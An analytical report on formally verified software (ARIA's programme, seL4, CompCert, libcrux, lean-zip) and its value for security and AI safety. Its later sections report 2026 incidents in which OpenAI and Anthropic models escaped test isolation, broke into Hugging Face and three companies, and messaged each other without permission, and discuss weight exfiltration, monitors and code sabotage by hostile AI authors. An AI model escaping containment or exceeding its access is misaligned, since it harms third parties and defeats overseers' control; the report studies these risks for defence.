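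The engineers have to prove that the invariant holds at the start, when no device has any connections, and that every operation preserves it. The operations are enrolling a device, approving it, changing its key, changing the policy and cancelling access. For example, if the laptop gets a new key and the control plane adds it to the pump controller's configuration without removing the old one, anyone who has copied the old key can still connect. The proof for key changes would fail until the programmer fixed this.

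Cancelling access is harder, because a device's settings may not match the control plane's records. Suppose the company reports the laptop stolen and the control plane deletes it from C(pump controller) in its own records. If the attacker blocks the update to the pump controller, the controller still accepts the laptop. A proof about the records alone would not rule this out.

One solution is to make every configuration expire after ten minutes unless the control plane renews it. Engineers could then prove that no properly working device accepts the laptop more than ten minutes after the company cancels its access. But if the control plane fails for longer than that, the pump controller will refuse everyone, possibly during an emergency. Engineers can state this trade-off exactly in a proof, but the water company has to decide how long the period should be. The new guarantee also depends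 on the pump controller's clock.

ARIA suggests taking the WireGuard protocol as given, ideally by using an existing verified version, and trusting the system that confirms people's identities. If that system mistakes an attacker for an employee, a control plane that works as specified will still give the attacker an employee's access. Undetected malware on the engineer's laptop can also reach the pumps, because the laptop is allowed to. The proof limits how far an attacker can spread from a captured device, but it doesn't make the device itself safe.

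### Proofs for code that people already use

ARIA's teams will mostly build new components. The Beneficial AI Foundation is instead working on proofs for curve25519-dalek, an existing cryptography library written in the Rust programming language and used by the messaging service Signal.

Libraries like this are good candidates for proof because their faults can be both very rare and very serious. The calculations use whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which are too big for a processor that handles 64 bits at a time. Programmers therefore split each number into five parts of about 51 bits. To multiply two numbers, the program multiplies the parts and adds up the products. Any bits beyond the 255th are multiplied by 19 and added back at the low end, because 2²⁵⁵ and 19 are equal modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19.

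The proof has to show that no intermediate sum is too large for its storage. If every part is below 2⁵⁴, each product is below 2¹⁰⁸. The largest sum adds one product to 19 times each of four others, so it is below 77 × 2¹⁰⁸, which is less than 2¹¹⁵ and fits in 128 bits. A mistake in this reasoning might affect one input in a billion billion. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who reads the code could work out which input to send.

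Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because engineers have to work out what it should do from the code and its documentation, and its programmers made choices without thinking about proofs. Results from the Vero benchmark give some support for this advice even when AI does the work, since agents sometimes proved more when they didn't have to keep the original algorithm.

One big advantage of proofs about existing code, though, is that nobody has to switch to new software. Users of curve25519-dalek would benefit from a proof without doing anything, as long as it covers the version they run. If AI makes difficult proofs easy enough to produce, this advantage could outweigh the extra work, especially for small libraries with many users.

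AI-assisted work in Lean has also produced verified code for data compression. The natural theorem is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a useful guarantee against data loss, but even a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies it. Anyone replacing an established compression library would also need a proof that the new one reads and writes the standard format correctly, since many files come from other people's software. A server that opens files from strangers needs a limit on memory use, because a tiny malicious file can expand to use all of the machine's memory.

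In Vero, people spent much longer preparing each repository than the agents spent on the programs and proofs. If that pattern holds for real products, most of the cost will be paying people to work on specifications, review and integration. But Vero's programs didn't have to be fast or fit into anyone's existing system, and these requirements have often determined whether a verified component found any users.

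### Replacing a part without changing the rest

Operators of power stations and water systems are reluctant to change working software. Some of it is decades old, and they can't easily switch the system off to install something new. ARIA therefore favours components that can be added at the edge of an existing system, such as a gateway for remote access. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and keeping the rest.

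Cryptographic functions are the clearest success so far. Mozilla began shipping elliptic-curve code from HACL*, a verified library, in Firefox in 2017. The Linux kernel also includes code from HACL*, which its version of WireGuard can use. In both cases, developers could replace a function with a verified one that takes the same inputs and must give the same outputs, and users didn't need to know.

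This success may not extend easily to bigger components. A cryptographic function has a precise standard and a few hundred lines of code, while a TLS server has many optional features, and customers rely on different ones. A bank, for example, could not use a verified server that lacked a feature it needed. Researchers have already verified a reference version of TLS 1.3, but ARIA says the remaining challenge is to match the speed and features of production software.

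### Speed

Verified software is often slower, though the difference can be small. Fisher and colleagues report that programs compiled with the verified compiler CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with the standard compiler GCC at a common setting. A verified file system ran at 80% of the speed of a comparable simple one, while a verified version of the SHA-256 and HMAC security functions was as fast as an old version of the OpenSSL library. Those functions had 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof.

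Verification slows programs indirectly. Programmers make software fast by adding special routes for common cases, and each route needs its own proof, so verification teams tend to stop adding them once the speed is good enough. In seL4, for example, the fast route for passing messages took 224 processor cycles before verification. The proof exposed a few rare faults, and the checks needed to fix them raised the figure to 259. Further work brought it down to 227, compared with 206 for an unverified competitor. Klein and colleagues also had a version that took 188, but had not yet spent the effort to verify it.

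For industrial control, the longest possible delay can matter more than the usual one. In 2014, Klein and colleagues could guarantee only that the seL4 kernel would respond to an interrupt, an urgent signal from a device, within about half a millisecond. They thought a tenth of that was achievable, but the kernel would have to pause in the middle of more operations, and proving that this was safe would have taken a lot of work. They note that half a millisecond is acceptable for many but not all systems with strict deadlines. AI-written proofs could help a lot by letting engineers keep optimisations that currently take too much work to verify.

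### Keeping the proof up to date

Infrastructure software may stay in use for decades, and every change to the code can break its proof. The seL4 team's experience shows how much the cost varies:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About one day | Two to three days |
| A new operation that combines existing ones | One day | About a week |
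| Interrupts and new memory features | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Temporary permissions for replying to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change was small but took a lot of work because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Some statements the team now needed turned out to be false, so they had to find new ones and prove them for the whole kernel. An organisation that buys verified software can't predict its maintenance costs from the number of lines that will change.

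AI may help here sooner than with completely new systems. Agents have done well at filling gaps in the proofs of existing projects, which is similar to repairing a proof after a small change. A change like the one in the last row needs someone to rethink why the system is correct, and benchmark results give much less reason to be confident that agents can do that. Verification also removes one common kind of maintenance. Klein and colleagues say they no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

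A proof has to be maintained along with the software it covers. If developers release an urgent fix without updating the proof, users are running unverified software again. ARIA's teams choose a new target every eight weeks and their funding ends in November 2027, so someone else will need to maintain each successful component. ARIA offers to introduce teams to investors and infrastructure operators, and may provide extra money for deployment, but it has not promised long-term maintenance.

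### Who pays when software fails

Even a fast, well-maintained verified component may not sell if buyers can't see the benefit and its maker doesn't pay for failures. Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. Suppose verifying a remote-access gateway costs its maker £1m, and without verification there is a 5% chance of a flaw that causes £100m of damage to customers. The expected damage is £5m, so verification that halves the risk saves customers £2.5m on average and is worthwhile for society. But a maker who isn't liable for the damage loses £1m by verifying the gateway, unless customers will pay more for a verified product.

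Liability would change this calculation, and insurance, regulation or purchasing rules could too. DARPA hoped military buyers would start to demand proofs, so that suppliers would develop the skills and then use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. Aviation regulators already require expensive software checks, so a manufacturer might pay for a proof by saving on some of them. A company that makes entertainment websites has no such incentive, and probably shouldn't have one for most of its software.

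Weaker tools have spread without any of this because they take developers little effort to use. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, which Facebook uses to analyse its own code. It checks each change in less than ten minutes, and developers must deal with any problems before they can submit their work. Infer rules out only a few kinds of error, far fewer than a full proof of correctness would. An Amazon engineer introduced a formal method to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" so that the name wouldn't put them off, and a larger group then adopted it.

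## Faults and attacks that proofs have not excluded

Software with a valid proof can still fail. Suppose engineers have proved that the water company's control plane gives each device exactly the connections that company policy allows. The pumps are still at risk if:

- the specification leaves something out, such as a limit on how many requests an approved laptop may send to a pump controller;
- an assumption about the environment is false, for example because a pump controller's clock runs slow and it keeps accepting expired configurations;
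- unverified code sits beside the verified code, such as a web page for editing the policy that has a flaw and lets anyone change it;
- the tools or the hardware misbehave, as when a compiler drops a check that is in the source code;
- an administrator misconfigures the system with a policy that lets the billing server connect to the pumps;
- an attacker deceives somebody, perhaps by posing as a contractor to get a laptop approved.

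Researchers who look for bugs in verified software mostly examine code, specifications and tools, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common misconfiguration and deception are.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and simulating lost network packets and failing disks.

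| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a Chapar client tested something that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported any program as verified |

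Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep a service running. Several came from false assumptions. For instance, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite a new value with an old one, so a user could see a reply without the message it answered.

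One crash even occurred in verified code. When a Verdi server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function that listed them ran out of memory. The function was correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

The IronFleet specification had a subtler problem in that it didn't require the server to carry out a repeated request only once. Clients resend a request when they get no answer. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment system built that way could pay a bill twice. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug because, unlike Fonseca and colleagues, they didn't understand the property they had proved to include this protection.

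The team found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which servers agree on the order of events. For comparison, it sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs (about 2%) were in protocols. So the proofs do seem to have prevented errors that mature products still contain, but those errors were a small share of the sample. About 70% of the bugs were in management tools and single-machine data storage, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked or left unverified. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals for the prototypes and the products, since the products are much bigger and the team searched for bugs differently.

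### Random tests of a verified compiler

Compilers are easier to compare with one another because they all do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's program gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC.

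CompCert, the verified compiler, also produced wrong programs without warning. Six of the bugs responsible were in the unverified part that reads the C source. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 1, because it handled the numbers as if they couldn't be negative. Two more came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The proof was valid for the processor as described, and the assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the oversized numbers.

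Csmith found bugs in the optimisation code of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's, which is verified. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could find no more wrong results in the development version. Csmith didn't generate some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion, so the result doesn't cover those. It is still some of the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover.

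### Verified cryptography and AI-verified code in 2026

The recent cases are less tidy than the compiler study, because people found them by auditing or attacking software that was still changing.

| Software | Fault | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| libcrux, a cryptography library | Wrong formula for expanding compressed numbers | Specification |
| libcrux | False claim that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | A proof that the default build never checked |
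| hpke-rs, an encryption library | Message counter that can return to zero, which lets attackers forge or read messages | Unverified code |
| lean-zip, a compression program | Crash when a file claims to be impossibly large | Unverified code |
| Lean | Memory error when a program requests an enormous array | Runtime library |
| Lean | Compiled code that disagrees with its mathematical definition | Compiled library code |

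The companies involved dispute what the first two faults mean. Cryspen develops libcrux. Its chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from a company that sells cryptographic audits, responded with three. ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen.)

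One of the three is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers, compresses numbers to save space. To expand a four-bit number, a program multiplies it by 3,329, adds 8, divides by 16 and drops the remainder. Adding 8, half of 16, rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for compression, so it expanded 0 to 104 instead of 0.

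The program used the correct formula, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and revealed the mistake. But the build accepted the connecting proof without checking it, and the documentation listed that part as verified. Similarly, the false claim about 12-bit numbers went undetected because the default settings skipped slow proofs.

By Symbolic Software's account, none of the three faults made the program compute a wrong answer, which fits Bhargavan's claim about the code. But it is unreasonable to call code verified if the build skipped the proof.

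*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint from Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differed considerably in how they documented their proofs and whether they ran them automatically.

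HACL*, the older library whose code Firefox uses, has a longer record. According to Bhargavan, it has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1% of the total.

The most informative test of AI-verified code is on lean-zip, a program that AI agents wrote and proved correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's attack on it in April 2026. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up because the program was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, tools that feed a program unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

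A 156-byte file can crash lean-zip. The file's stated size is several exabytes, and lean-zip's unverified archive reader tries to reserve that much memory. A similar file exposed an error in Lean's runtime library, which adds 24 bytes to the size an array needs. If a program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total wraps round to 23, and the program writes past the end of a tiny array. Every Lean program relies on that library, even if its own code has been proved correct.

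Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a case in which Lean's compiled code did not match its definitions. If a program requests one byte at an extremely distant position in a text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and an axiom audit exposes the trick because the proof relies on the assumption that the compiler is correct.

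The audit gives less protection to people who run verified software. A proof about a program that extracts text normally uses the definition, but users run the compiled code, so the proof can pass the audit even though the program returns the wrong text. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code within five days of the report.

### ARIA's case that defenders can win

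Attackers usually have an advantage because defenders must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one way in. ARIA argues in its cybersecurity call that this advantage comes from how people build software, and that "pure cyber" fundamentally favours the defender. It defines pure cyber as operations that consist of "sending bits through wires" to code reachable over a network or a bus, the wiring that connects parts of a machine. Such attacks work by making code behave in ways its designers didn't intend. ARIA says "there is nothing left for the attacker to find" if engineers can specify the permitted behaviour and prove that the code never departs from it.

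ARIA treats social engineering (deceiving people), misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels as out of scope. In a supply-chain attack, a criminal might replace a verified program with a different one before delivery to the customer. A physical side channel might reveal a secret key through a chip's power consumption.

The argument is valid if its conditions hold, but they are hard to meet. All the faults in the table above are in code, specifications or proofs, so ARIA's exclusions don't remove them. ARIA recognises much of this and wants to extend proofs from source code down to compiled programs and eventually hardware. It notes that the official descriptions of processors are often hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

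An attacker can sometimes learn a secret by measuring over a network how long a calculation takes. Bhargavan's slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, describe a check that forbids operations whose duration can depend on a secret, such as dividing a secret number. While verifying its own code, Cryspen's team found a fault of this kind, now called KyberSlash, which was also present in other widely used implementations. The check covers only source code, so it does not rule out leaks that the compiler or processor introduces.

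### How much of the damage is "pure cyber"

ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It cites Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2025* and Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* but doesn't say which figures it used or how it combined them, so the citations alone are weak support for the estimate.

ARIA lists phishing, other social engineering and supply-chain compromise as exclusions from its estimate. Its definition also excludes misconfiguration and physical side channels, but the list given with the estimate omits them. If the 30–40% includes losses from misconfigured systems, proofs about code could prevent only a smaller share.

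The share of attacks that exploit software flaws can also differ from the share of losses they cause. If 35 of 100 attacks exploit software flaws and cost £1m each, while the other 65 rely on deception and cost £3m each, software flaws account for 35% of the attacks but only about 15% of the losses. To estimate the share of losses, ARIA would need data on costs as well as on how attacks began.

The estimate could also be too low, because many attacks combine methods. An employee might open a malicious attachment, and the attacker might then use a software flaw to take over the company's servers. ARIA's wording excludes this attack because it relies on phishing, but verified software could still stop the second step. In HACMS, seL4 contained attackers who already controlled part of the computer.

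ARIA uses the estimate to value a robust defence at £1 trillion a year or more. It starts from the European Commission's estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and suggests the cost might have doubled by 2025. Thirty percent of £5 trillion is £1.5 trillion. The actual saving would be smaller because attackers who could no longer exploit software flaws would put more effort into deceiving people. ARIA's valuation is best treated as a rough guess at the size of the problem, and the case for verifying an important component doesn't depend on it.

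### Concentrating on what remains

Proofs can help defenders even if they don't rule out every attack. Bhargavan argues that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers and testers can focus on the rest. ARIA makes the same argument about shrinking the attack surface.

Suppose a company has 20 components that attackers can reach, and each independently has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw in a given year. The chance of at least one flaw is about 64%. If proofs eliminate the flaws in ten components, the chance falls to 40%. If the company then uses the time saved to halve the risk in each of the other ten, it falls to 22%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how defenders use the saved time.

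Fonseca and colleagues' results support the idea. The bugs they found lay at the boundary between verified and unverified components, which was typically only a few hundred lines of code. They built a testing toolkit that focuses on this boundary and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Its methods included deliberately damaging a program to see whether verification would fail, and giving the verifier a program it should reject.

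Reviewers can concentrate on the unverified parts only if they know which parts those are. A reviewer who trusted libcrux's documentation would have skipped parts that the build had never checked. Bhargavan said Cryspen had begun to make its documentation more precise. A more reliable safeguard is to generate the list of verified parts from the build, so that any proof the build skips shows up as missing.

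### Proofs compared with cheaper methods

To justify their extra cost, proofs have to do better than other ways of spending the same money. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply about Fonseca and colleagues' study, Jones (2017) asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources.

Nobody seems to have run a fair experiment, which would give several teams the same product to build and the same budget. One team could use C with extensive testing and fuzzing. Another could also use a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most errors that read or write the wrong part of memory. A third could add proofs. Independent attackers would then get equal time to attack each complete product, including its unverified parts. The results should include the number and severity of the flaws,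 the product's speed and features, and the cost of maintaining it for several years.

Yang and colleagues' work comes closest, since they gave verified and unverified compilers the same kind of tests. But the compilers didn't have equal budgets or the same features, and the study also shows how much testing can achieve. On a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong results fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002%, or two in a million, in version 2.8. That may be good enough for many users. But the test probably makes LLVM look more reliable than it is, because Csmith generated the programs and LLVM's developers had already been fixing bugs that Csmith found. The rate also rose to 7.5% in version 2.4, between those two versions. Rechecking a proof after every change would catch such a regression in the parts of the compiler that the proof covers.

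The comparison between lean-zip and zlib, the standard C library for the same job, is much weaker. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on zlib lists five vulnerabilities, including a serious memory overflow. Three are memory errors, which a memory-safe language would normally prevent. Lean is memory-safe, and lean-zip's main theorem is about recovering the original data, not about memory. Lean-zip's clean record in 105 million runs may therefore be due more to the language than to the proof, and an unproved version in Rust might have done as well. Zlib is also older and has more features.

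Proofs have a clearer advantage over memory-safe languages when a program can give a wrong answer without a memory error. Examples include rare arithmetic mistakes in cryptography that random tests miss, and servers that disagree about the order of events. For a program that mainly needs to survive malformed files, developers can sensibly start with a memory-safe language and fuzzing, then add proofs where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

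AI is also reducing the effort that testing takes. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the model found bugs by going beyond zlib's existing fuzzing setup. Some of the bugs arose only when the operating system was slow to accept data. If the effort needed for fuzzing falls as fast as the effort needed for proving, comparisons based on old figures will mislead, whether they favour fuzzing or proving.

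ARIA could fill part of this gap without a separate programme. It already plans to pay an independent team to attack verified components. If it also paid a team to build one of those components by conventional methods, in Rust with extensive fuzzing and the same budget, the attackers could test both versions.

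## What the tools contribute to AI safety without a full guarantee

Verified software can prevent ordinary security losses whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous. A tool contributes to AI safety only if it prevents some harm that an AI system would otherwise cause or help someone cause. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for every powerful AI system to carry a proof of its safety. But it also lists easier problems for engineers to solve before anyone works out how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct", starting with building computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials.

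### Harder targets for attackers who use AI

AI makes software flaws easier to find. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A criminal could use this ability, and so could an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Engineers can leave both with fewer flaws to exploit by verifying the components an attacker would have to get through.

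Verification becomes more valuable as attackers improve. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent barriers and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in each. The attack succeeds about 13% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% per barrier, it succeeds 73% of the time. If engineers then verify one barrier, and it still fails 5% of the time because of a wrong specification or assumption, the better attacker's chance of success falls to about 4%.

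The main weakness is coverage, because an attacker who can go around the verified barrier has no reason to attack it. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. ARIA's preferred add-on components are less ambitious but easier to deploy.

HACMS showed that verified barriers can withstand skilled human attackers. ARIA's attacking team has to use AI, so its results should be more relevant to AI safety. Even good results would not show whether organisations that install the components suffer less damage.

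### Keeping AI systems and their weights contained

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its owner's safeguards. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could escape its owner's control. Verified isolation could prevent some of this copying. ARIA invites proofs that weights, prompts and outputs stay confidential and unaltered, and that customers who share a computer can't reach each other's data.

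Some useful properties are simple enough to prove without a theory of the model's behaviour, such as a limit on how much data can leave the computer that holds the model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and a verified program limits the computer's outgoing connection to one gigabyte a day, copying them through that connection would take about 1,000 days. Compression would shorten this, and a popular public service might need a higher limit.

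The connections an AI system needs for its work are hard to specify safely, because each one is a possible escape route that the specification has to permit in some form.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives cheating as a main cause, since the models were looking for solutions to their test problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that Meta has also reported models breaking into real systems.

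Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models in these runs gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

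| Class of cause | Where it occurred | What formal tools could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | A service connected to OpenAI's test computers, and Hugging Face's servers | Removed those that broke a proved specification |
| Excess permission | The connected service, which could reach the internet | Enforced a narrower permission, once somebody had chosen it |
| Exposed credentials | Hugging Face users' credentials, which were publicly visible | Little, because the credentials were valid |
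| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's tests | Checked the settings against a written policy |
| Missing monitoring | OpenAI's tests | Ensured that every action passed through a monitor |
| Slow escalation | OpenAI's response to early signs | Nothing |

Proofs are best at removing software flaws, but the connected service was a commercial package manager, which supplies software to other computers. The package manager is probably far larger than anything AI agents have verified. A more realistic design would put a small verified program in front of the package manager to pass on requests for packages on a fixed list and drop everything else.

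A simple model could have exposed the excess permission. Suppose the test computer can send requests to the service, and the service can send requests to the internet. If engineers assume that the service only downloads approved packages, their model contains no route from the test computer to the internet. If they assume that an AI agent might take control of the service, the model contains a two-step route. A proof that the test computer was isolated, based on the first assumption, would have been logically valid but wrong about OpenAI's network.

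The agents also used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Engineers could try to prove non-interference, which means that nothing one agent does affects what another can observe. This is harder than blocking internet access because any shared resource can carry information. Such proofs also often leave out timing.

A proof about the test software would not have helped Anthropic if the settings allowed internet access. But a program could compare the settings with a written policy before each test and block the test if they differ. This check takes much less work than verifying the software, but the policy has to cover every connection, including those of any outside company that runs part of the test.

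OpenAI's account also supports simpler measures. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the software and instructions used in its public product can make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Both are OpenAI's own results, obtained with hindsight, but they suggest that a laboratory should extend its existing safeguards to internal tests without waiting for verified ones.

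Isolation doesn't change why the models tried to escape. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI now wants to train models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. The Vero benchmark already lets agents respond honestly to an impossible task, by accepting a proof that the specification can't be met. For a hacking task, though, an agent would have to prove that the target has no usable flaw, which could be harder than the task itself.

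### Using code without trusting its author

Because a kernel checks proofs from any source, a careless or hostile AI system has fewer opportunities to introduce a fault into a verified program. In ARIA's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This approach requires a sound kernel, a model that can write proofs, and a specification that covers the harm to be prevented.

The specification is the part most likely to fail. Suppose the company orders a backup program and specifies only that restoring a backup returns the original files. A program that also sends a copy of the files to a stranger meets this specification. The company can exclude it by also requiring that the program send nothing to any other computer. A hostile author will look for whatever requirement the company forgot, so the specification has to be more complete than one for an honest author.

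GPT-5.5's results in Vero show that agents can already prove most requirements for modest programs. But Vero tested whether agents could complete the work and did not instruct them to hide a harmful function. A more relevant experiment would instruct one model to sabotage a program and measure how often an independent team's specification stopped the sabotage.

### Models that people can inspect before they decide

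An AI system that recommends closing schools could explain why in prose, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the recommendation. It could instead write an epidemic model, state the model's assumptions, and supply a result that has been checked to follow from them. Officials could then change a doubtful infection rate and see whether the recommendation changes. They would still rely on the AI system to build the model, but they wouldn't have to accept its conclusion on trust.

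People need to be able to understand the tools' modelling languages, certificates and interfaces. For subjects such as climate science and economics, Ammann suggests checking models for consistency instead of correctness. For example, if a hospital model assumes that 2% of infected people need a bed and a vaccination model used with it assumes 5%, a tool can report the conflict without determining which figure is right. Dalrymple said in his November 2025 interview that he also wanted the toolkit to make systems of many AI agents auditable.

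Human review is likely to be the weakest part of the process. An AI system can write a model with thousands of assumptions, and an official with an hour to decide will read few of them. A formal model could even increase misplaced confidence, because it looks more rigorous than prose. HASH's pilots are a start, but there is still no good evidence that these tools help people reject bad AI advice.

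### Evidence that changes what others attempt

Demonstrations can also influence people who never use the software. If a verified gateway withstands attack and its cost is reasonable, a regulator might require similar gateways, and engineers might attempt projects they had thought impossible.

HACMS is an example of this effect. Dalrymple cited it in 2025 as proof that verified software can be meaningfully secure, and ARIA's cybersecurity call uses it as the main demonstration. But HACMS took years to lead to a new programme, and by then the official who had led it was joining ARIA as chief executive, so good results may need well-placed supporters to have much effect.

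Tegmark argued in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without evidence that they are safe. A verified gateway would be weak support for such a law, because it doesn't show that anyone can calculate those bounds for a general-purpose AI system. Regulators who thought it did might demand certificates that nobody can honestly supply, and companies might respond by certifying something trivial.

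ARIA's own account of its impact has three pathways, which Ammann calls direct, ecosystem and discursive:

- Direct impact comes from the systems that ARIA funds, starting with cybersecurity. Users can compare these with what they already have, so it is the easiest pathway to measure.
- Ecosystem impact comes from other people building on the open-source toolkit. Checked AI-written code and auditable models depend mostly on this, because they need many users in many fields.
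- Discursive impact comes from changing what engineers, governments and standards bodies believe is achievable.

Ammann expects the most important applications to appear after the programme ends in 2027. This is plausible for infrastructure, but it means ARIA could meet all its targets before anyone knows whether the broader approach has worked.

### The argument for provable safety, premise by premise

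Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AGI. Their case rests on six premises:

1. A powerful enough adversary may find any flaw that exists.
2. No adversary can fake a proof, and proofs are cheap to check.
3. People can describe the relevant physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them.
4. AI will soon be able to write the necessary programs and proofs.
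5. Developers can replace powerful neural networks with ordinary code that does the same work.
6. Powerful hardware everywhere will refuse to run code that lacks a proof.

One argument that systems without a safety proof must have flaws uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be possible to violate. This is sound in principle, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a proof can exist that nobody will ever find. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. A more modest claim, that strong attackers find flaws that testers miss, is enough to justify proofs for critical components. OpenAI's models did this when they escaped through unknown flaws in a setup that the company had tested.

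The premises about checking and finding proofs have held up best. Even Dickson (2024), whose *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed critique, accepts that AI will probably help with proofs. Dickson doubts that AI will help much with models and specifications until it reaches superintelligence, which would be too late. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for software, since the best model in Verus-SpecGym wrote specifications that passed every test for most of the contest problems. There is no comparable result for models of the human body or of society.

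The main disagreement is about how fully the world can be described. Dickson points out that proofs apply to symbols, while AI causes harm in a physical world that nobody has fully described or measured. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. That is far from a guarantee, but saving one mission in ten would be a large benefit.

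DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the real proposal covers only machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Engineers could build such a machine by having it check each order against a list, without simulating anyone's body. This is a good defence of the narrow proposal, but the list wouldn't include a pathogen that an AI system had just invented, and Tegmark and Omohundro's broader wording is open to Dickson's objection.

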